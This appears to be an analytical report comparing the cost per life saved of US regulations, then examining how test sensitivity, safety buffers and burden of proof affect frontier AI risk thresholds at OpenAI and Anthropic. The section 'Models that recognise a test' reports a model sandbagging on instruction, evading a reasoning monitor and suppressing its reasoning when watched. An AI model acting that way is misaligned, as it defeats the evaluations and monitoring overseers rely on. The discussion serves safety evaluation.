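*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) extended the comparison to medicine. The researchers took 587 measures from published analyses and divided the net cost of each by the years of life it saved. Because the original analyses had used different methods, the researchers set common definitions and revised the published figures where they could.

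Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

Tammy Tengs and John Graham had national figures for 185 of these measures. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), they asked experts how widely each measure was used, and estimated that each year the country spent $21.4 billion on them and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum first on the measures that save a year of life at the lowest cost would save about 1.23 million years, according to Tengs's summary for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a think tank. The gain is equivalent to roughly 60,000 lives a year.

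In one of her examples, screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Moving $45,000 a year from these controls to screening would have added 192 years of life and made almost no difference to the plants' workers.

A real government could not easily do this. If a phosphorus company stops paying for emission controls, it keeps the money, and newborns benefit only if the government taxes those savings. An AI developer is closer to the imaginary planner because it pays for biological filters and cyber monitoring from one budget.

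### Rules that never took effect

The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling criticized both sets of results. In *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), she pointed out that many of the costliest rules in Morrall's table had never taken effect, often because the agency itself had decided they weren't worth the money.

She was right about the top of the range, where the most expensive entry, at $72 billion a life, was only a proposal to limit formaldehyde in workplaces. Without the proposed and rejected rules, the gap between the cheapest and most expensive entries falls from 720,000-fold to 1,320-fold. But Morrall had also reported the final rules separately, so his main conclusion doesn't depend on the proposed and rejected ones.

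The same objection applies more strongly to Tengs and Graham's study. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that the EPA had never implemented 79 of the study's 90 environmental measures. Tengs had testified that she and Graham assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. They must therefore have treated at least 59 of the 79 as partly in place, so they may have reallocated money that nobody was spending. The study also listed some measures more than once, including five entries for phosphorus plants.

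Tengs replied that firms might have adopted some of these controls voluntarily, and that the experts had judged how much firms had done so. Heinzerling found it implausible that firms would voluntarily adopt controls costing millions of dollars per life saved. Tengs did not say which controls the experts had in mind.

Imaginary spending can't explain the whole result, however. Government regulations accounted for $4.11 billion of the $21.4 billion. If none of that money was really spent, removing it would cut the planner's budget by 19%. The years of life saved would fall by at most 19%, to about 990,000, because the planner buys the cheapest years first. That is still some 400,000 more than Tengs and Graham's estimate for existing spending. The duplicates could reduce the gain further, but the study doesn't give enough detail to tell by how much.

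The criticism is more damaging to how people used the study. Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder", and other commentators blamed regulation for the 60,000 deaths. Yet over half the potential gain was in medicine, and less than 2% would have come from moving money within the EPA's programmes.

### Discounting future lives

Collapsible steering columns start saving lives with the first crash, while limits on arsenic prevent cancers decades later. Morrall estimated that OSHA's arsenic rule would save 11.7 lives a year, but according to Heinzerling, his 10% discount rate reduced that to about 0.35. A delay of 37 years would have that effect. If the delay and the cost stay the same, other discount rates give very different results for the same rule:

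| Discount rate | Cost per life, arsenic rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | $2.8 million |
| 3% | $8 million |
| 5% | $17 million |
| 10% | $92.5 million |

Heinzerling recalculated the costs from the agencies' own estimates of benefits, without discounting. On this basis, all but two of the rules cost less than $5 million per life saved, which was reasonable at a time when studies commonly valued a statistical life at $3 million to $7 million.

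Morrall defended discounting future lives by arguing that it would be absurd to discount costs but not lives. A rule that saved 100 lives in ten years would otherwise rank above an equally expensive one that saved 99 lives now. Tengs added that without discounting, a government should never spend anything on saving lives, since it could always invest the money and save more people later. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, Heinzerling (2002) calls this argument "fantastical". She explains in an earlier article that the cost of saving lives may rise over time, and that action taken decades from now can't prevent today's exposure to a carcinogen.

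The defenders make a reasonable case for some discounting, but not for a rate of 10%. Tengs and Graham used 5%, and even at that rate, as Heinzerling notes, a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death today. In a table of AI safeguards, a high discount rate would hardly change the apparent harm from cyber attacks that happen within weeks of a model's release, but it would greatly reduce the apparent harm from slow weapons programmes or from sabotage that leads to a catastrophe decades later.

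### Missing benefits and costs estimated in advance

Morrall counted injuries prevented as well as deaths, but Tengs and Graham counted only years of life saved. Heinzerling objected that this leaves out much of what environmental rules are for, such as preventing non-fatal illness and protecting wildlife. Tengs answered, correctly, that medical and safety measures also have benefits missing from the study. But as Heinzerling replied, a helmet law does nothing for an ecosystem, so the omission probably understates the benefits of pollution controls the most.

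The costs are uncertain too, because agencies estimate them before a rule takes effect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Heinzerling Calls Out Misleading Cost Claims on Environmental Regulations* cites the acid rain programme of 1990, which cost far less than analysts had expected, partly because it encouraged new technology. Morrall knew that firms often find cheaper ways to comply, but thought that agencies also had reasons to understate costs, so he didn't adjust most of their figures. The ratios between rules stay the same if agencies overestimate all costs by the same factor, but if they overestimate the cost of pollution controls by more than other costs, the true spread is narrower than the tables show.

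### How much variation survives

Morrall (2003), in *Saving Lives*, answered his critics with a new list of 76 rules that agencies had issued between 1967 and 2001. He argued that most of the specific criticisms rested on mistakes and misrepresentations. He still found wide differences in cost-effectiveness, with cancer rules doing worse than rules on safety or heart disease. The new list resolves the objection about rules that never existed, but not the dispute over discounting.

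Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) describes another study, based on the EPA's own estimates of cancer deaths. The study put the cost per life saved at $49 million for a ban on asbestos, which a court overturned in 1991, and $51.5 million for rules on 19 pesticides. These figures suggest that high cost estimates don't come only from Morrall's adjustments.

Some of the variation probably reflects disagreement between analysts. Tengs and colleagues' list contains two estimates for controlling arsenic at glass plants, $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life, and two for banning a type of foam insulation, $11,000 and $220,000. Since estimates for the same measure can differ twentyfold, a twentyfold gap between two different measures is weak evidence that regulators treated them unequally. Without discounting, the arsenic rule costs 28 times as much per life as the steering columns, only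 a little more than the twentyfold difference between analysts.

The thousandfold differences therefore depend heavily on the 10% discount rate. Differences of tenfold or more would probably remain under any reasonable assumptions, because the transportation rules cost so little per life saved.

### Whether common values narrowed the gap

One remedy is for agencies to agree on what preventing a death is worth. In 1985 they were far from agreement. ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988) quotes an EPA official who told Congress that the agency's value of $1 million per life was "in essence an arbitrary figure".

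Central review seems to have helped somewhat. A 1981 executive order required agencies, as far as the law allowed, to issue rules only when the benefits exceeded the costs. Morrall's first study found that the variance in cost per life saved across the 15 final rules issued under the order was a third of its earlier level. The average cost fell from $30.4 million to $17 million, but the median rose from $1.3 million to $2.8 million. With so few rules, one or two extreme values could account for much of the drop in variance.

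The economist W. Kip Viscusi found that agencies' discounting later became more consistent. But the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Policy* reported in 2005 that their rules often cost far more per life saved than the value the agencies placed on a life, because many laws restrict how far an agency may consider costs. Adopting a common value of life can't equalize rules if the law stops an agency from acting on it. These comparisons are at least two decades old, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

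### Intended and unintended differences

A difference in cost per life saved isn't always a mistake. Congress chose to demand near-absolute protection from some health hazards, and the public may want to spend more on preventing cancer than on preventing car crashes, for reasons that a count of deaths leaves out. But probably no one chose a gap of 75 to 1. Lawmakers wrote each statute separately, and the gap became visible only when someone put the results in one table.

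Even people who want extra protection from a hazard have some reason to limit spending on it. According to a Mercatus Center summary, James Broughel and Viscusi calculated that a rule costing more than $99.3 million per life saved will probably increase deaths overall, because it leaves people less money to spend on their own health.

### A table for AI safeguards

A similar table for AI would need the yearly cost of each safeguard, including the legitimate uses it prevents, and the expected harm with and without it. The American dispute suggests that the table should also show whether each safeguard is in operation or only planned, give the harm both with and without discounting, and note any unmeasured benefits. It should give the cost of the last improvement as well as the average.

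The estimates discussed so far fill very little of it:

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Measures against biological misuse, including screening of DNA orders | Missing | About 850 deaths a year, if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus |
| OpenAI's monitoring of Astra | About 20% more computing; dollar figure missing | Missing |
| Filters against cyber misuse | Missing | Missing |
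| Stronger protection of model weights | Missing | Missing, and spread over several domains |
| Controls on misaligned systems | Missing | Verbal ratings only |

The figure of 850 is the difference between the forecasts with and without safeguards in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. It covers a package of measures, so how much of the difference is due to the developer is also unknown.

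No row has both a cost and a number of deaths prevented, so nobody can yet calculate a cost per life for any of these safeguards, but either number is enough for a break-even test. At $14 million a life, preventing 850 deaths a year would justify spending up to about $12 billion a year on the biological package. For monitoring, the test starts from the cost. If the computing for a model like Astra cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), monitoring would add $200 million and would be worth the money if it prevented at least about 14 expected deaths a year.

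Developers could fill in much of the cost column from their own financial records. Losses to legitimate users whose requests were refused would be harder to estimate, but a developer could sample those requests and ask the users what they lost.

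## How test sensitivity and safety buffers change a threshold's stringency

Two thresholds that allow the same expected harm on paper can allow very different amounts in practice, because a developer has to infer a model's capability from test scores and decide which score is close enough to the dangerous level to require safeguards. The harm allowed in practice depends on test sensitivity, the probability that an evaluation detects a dangerous capability that is present. It also depends on the safety buffer, the gap between the test result that triggers action and the capability level thought dangerous.

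### A score with an error in it

Suppose a test score equals the model's true capability plus a random error. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the error, and about two-thirds of scores fall within one standard deviation of the truth. The developer acts once the score comes within a distance *b* of the danger level. Tests may also draw out too little capability, for instance because testers use weak prompts or stop too soon. Call that shortfall *u*. For a model exactly at the danger level:

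probability of a miss = Φ(*u* − *b*)

Here *u* and *b* are in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed error is less than *z*.

| Buffer, *b* | Miss rate, full capability drawn out | Miss rate, one standard deviation too little | False alarms for a model two standard deviations below danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 50% |

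The false alarms in the last column assume that the test draws out the model's full capability.

Suppose a developer sets two thresholds at 50 added expected deaths a year, and each standard deviation of capability doubles the harm. In one domain, the tests reveal a model's full capability and the developer acts two standard deviations below the threshold, so it has an even chance of catching a model that would add only 12.5 deaths. In the other domain, there is no buffer and the tests understate capability by one standard deviation, so the developer doesn't have an even chance until the model would add 100 deaths. The second threshold is eight times as lenient, even though the two could be worded identically.

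Repeating a test reduces only the random part of the error. The average of four runs has half the standard deviation of one. If all four fall short by the same amount as before and there is no buffer, averaging them raises the miss rate from 84% to 98%, because the average varies less around a score that is too low.

### Who has to prove what

A developer can act unless it has ruled out a dangerous capability, or act only once someone has shown that the capability exists. Suppose the test score is the only evidence, and that a 5% chance of danger counts as ruling the capability out and a 95% chance counts as showing it. The first rule then triggers at a score 1.64 standard deviations of measurement error below the danger level, and the second at 1.64 above it. A model exactly at the danger level would fail to trigger the first rule 5% of the time and the second 95% of the time. If harm doubles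 with each standard deviation, the second rule is more lenient by a factor of about ten, measured by the harm at which each rule triggers.

The choice between the rules implies a view about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss causes a loss of *L* and a false alarm causes a loss of *C*, acting is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). A developer that acts at 5% treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one that waits for 95% does the reverse. Waiting for 95% is hard to defend where a miss could kill thousands of people. But halting development costs far more than adding a filter, so a developer could reasonably demand more evidence before a halt.

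OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company has applied the stricter rule, treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". But the framework gives this as an example of a safety margin and doesn't commit OpenAI to doing the same in every domain. It also leaves the final determination to a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI could therefore apply different burdens of proof to biology, cyber and self-improvement without violating the framework.

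### Biology: a precaution that has lasted

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate software. OpenAI treated it as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, "should be precautionarily treated as High", and that further laboratory studies may change this conclusion.

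The rating relies mainly on four question-and-answer tests. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
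| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two thresholds on its raw scores and three when every refusal counts as a correct answer. This adjustment corrects for the shortfall *u* in the model above, probably by too much, since Astra would have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly. OpenAI calls the adjusted result a conservative upper bound.

The indicative thresholds may be less cautious. Three of the four correspond to the 80th percentile of human experts, whereas the High threshold concerns help given to novices. On the virology test, the average expert scored 22.1%. A novice who could consult an average virologist might already be dangerous, in which case a threshold of 31% is too high. But a model that answers questions well may still fail to get a novice through an experiment, which is why laboratory trials matter.

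Active Site's trial with 153 novices shows how the burden of proof can determine whether a developer adds safeguards. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The group with AI did slightly worse on the main outcome, but when the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both 1, meaning no effect, and 2, meaning a doubling, so a developer that waits for proof of uplift would do nothing, while one that wants to rule out a doubling would add safeguards.

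The trial was also too small to reliably detect the size of effect that a threshold might specify. If AI had doubled the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. Finding it 80% of the time would have required about 640 novices. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5%, the illustrative threshold derived earlier from epidemic forecasts, just as reliably would require nearly 3,000. Laboratory trials are the most realistic tests in biology, but at any affordable size they are among the least sensitive. They are also slow, and by the time this one appeared, the models it tested, from the summer of 2025, were no longer the newest.

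At OpenAI's Critical level for biology, the precaution is weaker. OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra fell below the indicative threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it "does not need to be treated as Critical". But three of the tests are new, and OpenAI calls their thresholds preliminary and difficult to set. It consulted 14 outside experts on each. All four use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous skill, so a model could be better at the real thing than at the stand-in. SecureBio, which tested Astra before release, recorded its highest scores yet on two virology tests and on a test of evading DNA-order screening, although its experts doubted that the best evasion plan was practical.

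Anthropic's higher biological threshold has a similar weakness. Webull, a trading platform, reports that in August Anthropic did not go as far as saying its models could replace the scarce experts needed for a new weapon, and stressed its uncertainty about that risk. Zvi points out that the reworded threshold covers only whether a model can replace these experts. A model that made new weapons easier to develop in another way might not meet the threshold, however good the test.

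### Cyber: 25 days from suspicion to finding

For Astra's cyber rating, OpenAI began with the same rule as in biology and then gathered enough evidence to drop it. Its 7 August announcement relied on tests from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. OpenAI compared the step to its June 2025 preparations, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The company had already tightened its controls, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that it had not yet classified the model as Critical.

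By 18 August, OpenAI was citing "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, and it confirmed the finding on 1 September. The provisional stage lasted 25 days, whereas the provisional stage for the biological threshold has lasted more than a year.

Cyber tests can settle the question faster because a success directly demonstrates the capability. If a model breaks into a real browser, evaluators don't have to estimate whether its skills would transfer to the real world. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack, and it did the same to the core of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's experts supervised these tests but were not allowed to give the model ideas.

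A failed attempt proves much less than a successful one. OpenAI reports that the first browser attack took 29 hours, with up to 64 copies of the model working as subagents, and that the target lacked some of the protections in the released version. Breaking the released version took another 12 hours. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure, and the developer's testing budget would in effect have raised the threshold.

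The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model either completes the whole attack or does not. This result is easier to interpret than a quiz score, but it depends on how testers count successes across repeated attempts. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, used ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%, so a single attempt at each would have produced about six successes. Counting a scenario as solved after any success is the more sensitive rule, and it suits attacks that can be retried. A simulated network can also overstate a model's ability if it has no defenders who would respond to an alarm.

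Other errors inflate scores too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but in one task it failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling another from its training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra also did far better than its predecessor on this version, and used two previously unknown flaws.

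A strict reader could still dispute the Critical rating. The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own results against the browser and operating system support the rating, and the threshold can also be met through an alternative condition about new kinds of attack. OpenAI evidently gave the rating before it was certain that every part of the wording was met, which made the threshold somewhat stricter than a literal reading would.

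### Automated research: tests with a ceiling

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a model can work by itself. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it was using in mid-2026, because the suite has too few tasks that long. The test may therefore fail to distinguish a model that can do a week's work from one that can do a month's.

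With a ceiling like this, the burden of proof determines when a developer acts. If the dangerous level is above the ceiling, no score can show that a model has reached it, so a developer that waits for such proof will never act. A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out the danger has to act as soon as scores reach the top of the scale, unless it finds other evidence that rules the danger out.

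Anthropic faced this situation with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's third-party summary of the system card, the model beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's tests of automated research. In one task, it made a piece of code run 399 times faster. Opus 4.6 had managed 190 times, less than its predecessor's 252, so these scores are also noisy. Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview had not met the threshold. It attributed the unusually large capability gain to human researchers' work, and judged that the model could not replace its research staff, especially senior staff. It held this view with less confidence than for any earlier model.

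By August, Anthropic had an even stronger internal model, whose gains no longer showed up on the company's most concrete tests. Zvi reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of models' ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

OpenAI treats its model as dangerous in biology, where two of the tests may have reached their ceiling, whereas Anthropic treats its automated research threshold as unmet even though the tests have reached theirs, while both look for better evidence. Anthropic's choice is defensible, since a model that excels at short, well-defined tasks may be far from replacing a whole research department. But it places the burden of proof on those who think the model has crossed the threshold.

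Outsiders can hardly check such a judgement from public documents. METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, and for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) it had a version with five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use its original review instead, because that review assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it.

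OpenAI replaced its own worn-out tests in this domain. One new test consists of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, each of which took experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold, and OpenAI concluded that the model "does not reach our High threshold" for self-improvement. With only 41 problems, chance gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, so a model slightly above the threshold could easily score below it. The rating currently makes little difference, because a High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls that Astra's biological and cyber ratings already require.

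### Models that recognise a test

Test errors can come from the model as well as the testers. A model can perform worse on purpose, or behave better when it recognises a test.

OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor had caught nearly all the deliberate errors made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

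If Astra had dropped the same 16 points on each of the four biology tests, it would have passed two of the adjusted thresholds instead of three. Nothing suggests it did, and in these experiments it was following instructions. But the possibility weakens every rating based on a low score, while high scores remain good evidence. Astra's Critical rating in cyber is therefore less affected by this problem than its below-High rating in self-improvement.

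For misalignment, recognition is a more direct problem because the tests measure how a model chooses to behave. OpenAI built decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI later added to its system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Another experiment suggests why. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and merely mentioned that a monitor could see its reasoning, the model wrote much less reasoning, and at the highest effort it sometimes wrote none. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every successful attack.

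Outside reviewers have raised the same concern about Anthropic. METR thought some conclusions in the company's 2025 pilot report might be overconfident, partly because of how the report treated evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely in the model the report covered. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test whether it does so in long tasks.

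A larger buffer helps little against an AI model that chooses how far to underperform. In the detection model, a buffer of two standard deviations makes up for a shortfall of one, but the AI model could choose a shortfall of more than two.

### Buffers, retesting and early warnings

OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" in its Frontier Governance Framework but doesn't give their size. Anthropic's old buffer was a sixfold increase in scale, but connecting that to a test score took a separate argument. Without a buffer size in test-score terms, a reader can't use the table above to work out how often either company would miss a dangerous model.

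The buffer also has to cover any capability a model gains between tests. If capability grows by half a standard deviation a month, a buffer of two standard deviations lasts four months. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and their information can be a month old. Zvi notes that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. At the assumed growth rate, a six-month gap plus a one-month delay would require a buffer of 3.5 standard deviations, although Anthropic also promises a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

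OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly ties testing to releases. The company tests each new frontier model before deployment, and tests a version during development if it expects severe risk at that stage. It also starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding, which creates a buffer in time rather than in capability.

Both companies also apply an earlier model's result to some later models. Under OpenAI's framework, a smaller or adapted version of a model that was below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a large gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one. Such comparisons save effort and are sound if the first assessment was, but if the first test missed a danger, the assessment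 of every model that relies on it will miss that danger too.

A lower threshold can serve as an early warning for a higher one, but the length of the warning varies. OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026 and confirmed its first Critical one on 1 September, about seven months later. In biology, its first High rating was in July 2025, and no model had reached Critical by September 2026. The warning was therefore at least twice as long in biology as in cyber.

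OpenAI had expected to use the warning period to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still using the 2025 thresholds when it tested Astra. It had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, but it introduced several important controls, such as monitoring for every Astra agent, only after it had the test results. It started earlier on biology, where it is already preparing scenarios and possible safeguards for a Critical model and has held a two-day workshop with 25 specialists.

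### What false alarms cost

A developer that rates a safe model as dangerous needlessly restricts all its users. Even when the rating is right, the resulting safeguards will stop some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may interrupt tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but a task run through OpenAI's API is lost.

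Security defenders bear much of the burden of safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra on writing sample attacks, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the standard safeguards, compared with 92% for vetted users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive work. Almost all of this loss predates the Critical rating, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated High, completed only 5% with standard safeguards. For this kind of work, wrongly rating a model High would therefore do a lot of harm, and wrongly moving it from High to Critical would add little.

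The measured harm from false alarms is lower in biology. On OpenAI's test of harmless biology questions, Astra refused about 2%, up from 1% for its predecessor. Those questions may not represent what researchers ask, and one refusal in the middle of an experiment can matter more than the low refusal rate implies. Still, if false alarms really do less harm in biology, the formula above implies a lighter burden of proof there, and OpenAI's long precaution is consistent with that.

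### Which thresholds are stricter than they read

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is the clearest case of a threshold that is stricter in practice than on paper. The written threshold describes a model that can give a novice meaningful help, but OpenAI has applied the safeguards for over a year without establishing that any of its models can. OpenAI itself calls the rating precautionary, so the threshold is fairly certain to be stricter in practice, but how much stricter is unknown. The trial's interval reaches 2.62, so the 2025 models may already have met the written threshold, and OpenAI may simply have guessed correctly that they did.

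The evidence doesn't cover all of biology. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on new tests whose sensitivity is uncertain, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons depends on a judgement about scarce experts.

OpenAI applied its Critical cyber threshold more strictly than written for 25 days in August, and has applied it roughly as written since. Anthropic's threshold for automated research has probably been more lenient than its wording, since models have surpassed the concrete tests without triggering it. This conclusion is less certain because Anthropic also relies on evidence that outsiders can't see, which may be good enough to rule out the danger.

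Zvi expects companies to rewrite or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, which makes the threshold more lenient. He also expects them to act if an obviously risky model falls just short, which makes the threshold stricter. A developer could limit the leniency by publishing, before it tests a model, the score at which it will act and the size of its buffer.

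## Arguments for making some thresholds stricter than others

A threshold can look unusually strict and still allow as much expected harm as any other. In the worked example with a tolerance of 50 expected deaths a year, the limit on the biological attack was a hundred times tighter than the limit on the cyber attack only because the biological attack would kill a hundred times as many people, so the difference needs no special argument.

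Many of the usual reasons for stricter biology thresholds are reasons to expect more harm. Pathogens spread, vaccines take months, and some terrorists want to kill as many people as possible. Each fact raises the probability of an attack or the number of deaths, so it belongs in the estimate of expected harm. An analyst who then tightens the threshold again because pathogens spread is counting the spread twice. An argument for real inequality in stringency has to hold even when two domains have the same expected harm over the same period, as the argument from costlier safeguards does.

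### Harm that nobody can undo

After a bad release, developers can learn from the mistake and tighten filters or withdraw the model, but some harms would leave them no chance to do so. They should therefore require safeguards at a lower level of estimated risk where the harm would be permanent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is equally likely to add no deaths or 100 deaths a year, and that six months of use would reveal which. If the developer can then withdraw the model, releasing it causes 25 expected deaths. If the developer has published the weights and people use them for five years, releasing it causes 250. An estimate of expected harm captures this tenfold difference if it covers all five years and allows for withdrawal. The annual figure of 50 expected deaths, which is the same for both releases, does not. Much of the argument from irreversibility is therefore a correction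 to a careless estimate of expected harm.

Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to have a larger margin of safety the more consequential and irreversible the harm is. Risk estimates can be wrong, and some errors are easier to recover from than others. If a developer underestimates ordinary cybercrime by a factor of ten, the losses will reveal the error and it can respond, but after an irreversible catastrophe it would discover the error too late. This is a reason to set a stricter threshold for the domain with less reversible harm, even if both domains have the same central risk estimate.

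It is less clear which domains should get the larger margin. Death is permanent whatever causes it, and nobody can recall published weights, whether the danger is biological or cyber. The argument from irreversibility supports stricter rules for publishing weights than for deploying a model that the developer can switch off. Among the domains, it is strongest for loss of control, because people might lose the ability to correct anything afterwards. By contrast, an outbreak eventually ends, and a company can restore its files from backups.

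Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for early safeguards, which a developer can lift later, than for a long halt.

### Aversion to very large accidents

Regulators can draw the accident limits compared earlier as a curve of frequency against the number of deaths, *N*. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch university textbook, defines such a curve partly by a base point and a slope. In symbols:

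highest acceptable frequency = *C* / *N*ᵃ

Here *C* is the limit for accidents with at least one death, and −*a* is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The British limit for dangerous goods has a slope of −1, while the Dutch and Swiss limits have a slope of −2, under which an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer.

Dutch nuclear rules also use a slope of −2, according to Koessler and colleagues. They allow accidents with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, 100 deaths once in 10 million years, and 1,000 deaths once in a billion years. At each step, the expected number of deaths they allow falls tenfold. If the same slope applied all the way down to single deaths, one accident that killed 1,000 people would count a thousand times as much as 1,000 accidents that killed one person each.

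The usual argument for such a rule is that a death count leaves out some of the damage a disaster does. A disaster can overwhelm hospitals, break up communities and shock a whole country, while the same number of deaths in small accidents goes largely unnoticed. Harm therefore grows faster than the death toll, and limits should tighten faster too.

The first premise is true, but that extra damage should be counted as part of expected harm, and it can hardly justify a slope of −2. To justify that slope, the extra damage from an accident with 1,000 deaths would have to be as bad as another 999,000 deaths. A regulator that chooses this slope is mostly expressing a preference about how deaths should be grouped.

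The objection to that preference is that every death counts equally. Suppose a regulator can remove either a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000 people, or a hazard that kills 100 people a year one at a time. Removing the accident risk prevents 10 expected deaths a year, while removing the hazard prevents 100. A regulator that applied a slope of −2 would remove the accident risk, accept 90 more expected deaths a year, and have to explain to the victims' families why a death in a small accident matters less.

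This objection is convincing for accidents that a country can absorb. It is weaker for events so large that a society might not recover, because the harm would then extend far beyond the deaths themselves. A regulator could reasonably keep the slope at −1 up to some very high toll, perhaps a million deaths, and make it steeper beyond that.

The choice of slope greatly affects how strict the limits for AI are. If the regulator in the worked example kept its cyber limit and applied a slope of −2, the yearly limit for a loss-of-control event that killed 10 million people would fall from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2 billion. No developer could show that it met this limit, so the rule would in practice be a ban.

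### Risks that nobody can estimate

Suppose nobody can tell whether a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. One argument is that the developer should be stricter than it would be about a risk known to be 1 in 10,000 (halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale), because releasing a dangerous model would be much worse than restricting a safe one.

Here too, expected harm already accounts for part of the case for a stricter threshold. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the average is about 1 in 200, which is 50 times the halfway figure. Precaution adds to that case only if the developer gives the worse possibility more weight than its probability warrants, or refuses to assign probabilities at all. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a choice about which errors to prefer, and say that a regulator more worried about missed dangers than about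 false alarms should set a stricter limit.

Setting stricter thresholds for dangers with higher worst-case estimates can discourage research. For example, two dangers might each really cause 30 expected deaths a year. Researchers have studied the first and estimate between 20 and 40, while nobody has studied the second, and guesses range from 0 to 3,000. A regulator that goes by the top of each range will treat the second as 75 times as dangerous. Anyone who wants the second to stay strictly regulated then has a reason not to study it.

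The rule can also divert effort from known harms. If $10 million a year would prevent 15 deaths from the first danger but one from the second, moving the money to the second would result in 14 more deaths a year.

A developer can limit both problems by making the extra strictness temporary. It could add a margin for a poorly understood danger, pay for research on that danger, and commit to reviewing the margin on a fixed date. This works best where tests can resolve the uncertainty quickly, as they did for Astra's cyber rating but have not yet for biology.

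The precautionary argument recommends stricter thresholds for dangers that are less well understood. Developers often do the reverse and may set no threshold for the least understood dangers, as when Anthropic left out persuasion.

### Skills that repair as well as break

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. If a model's help to defenders prevents more harm than its help to attackers causes, the developer could let cyber capability rise further before adding safeguards.

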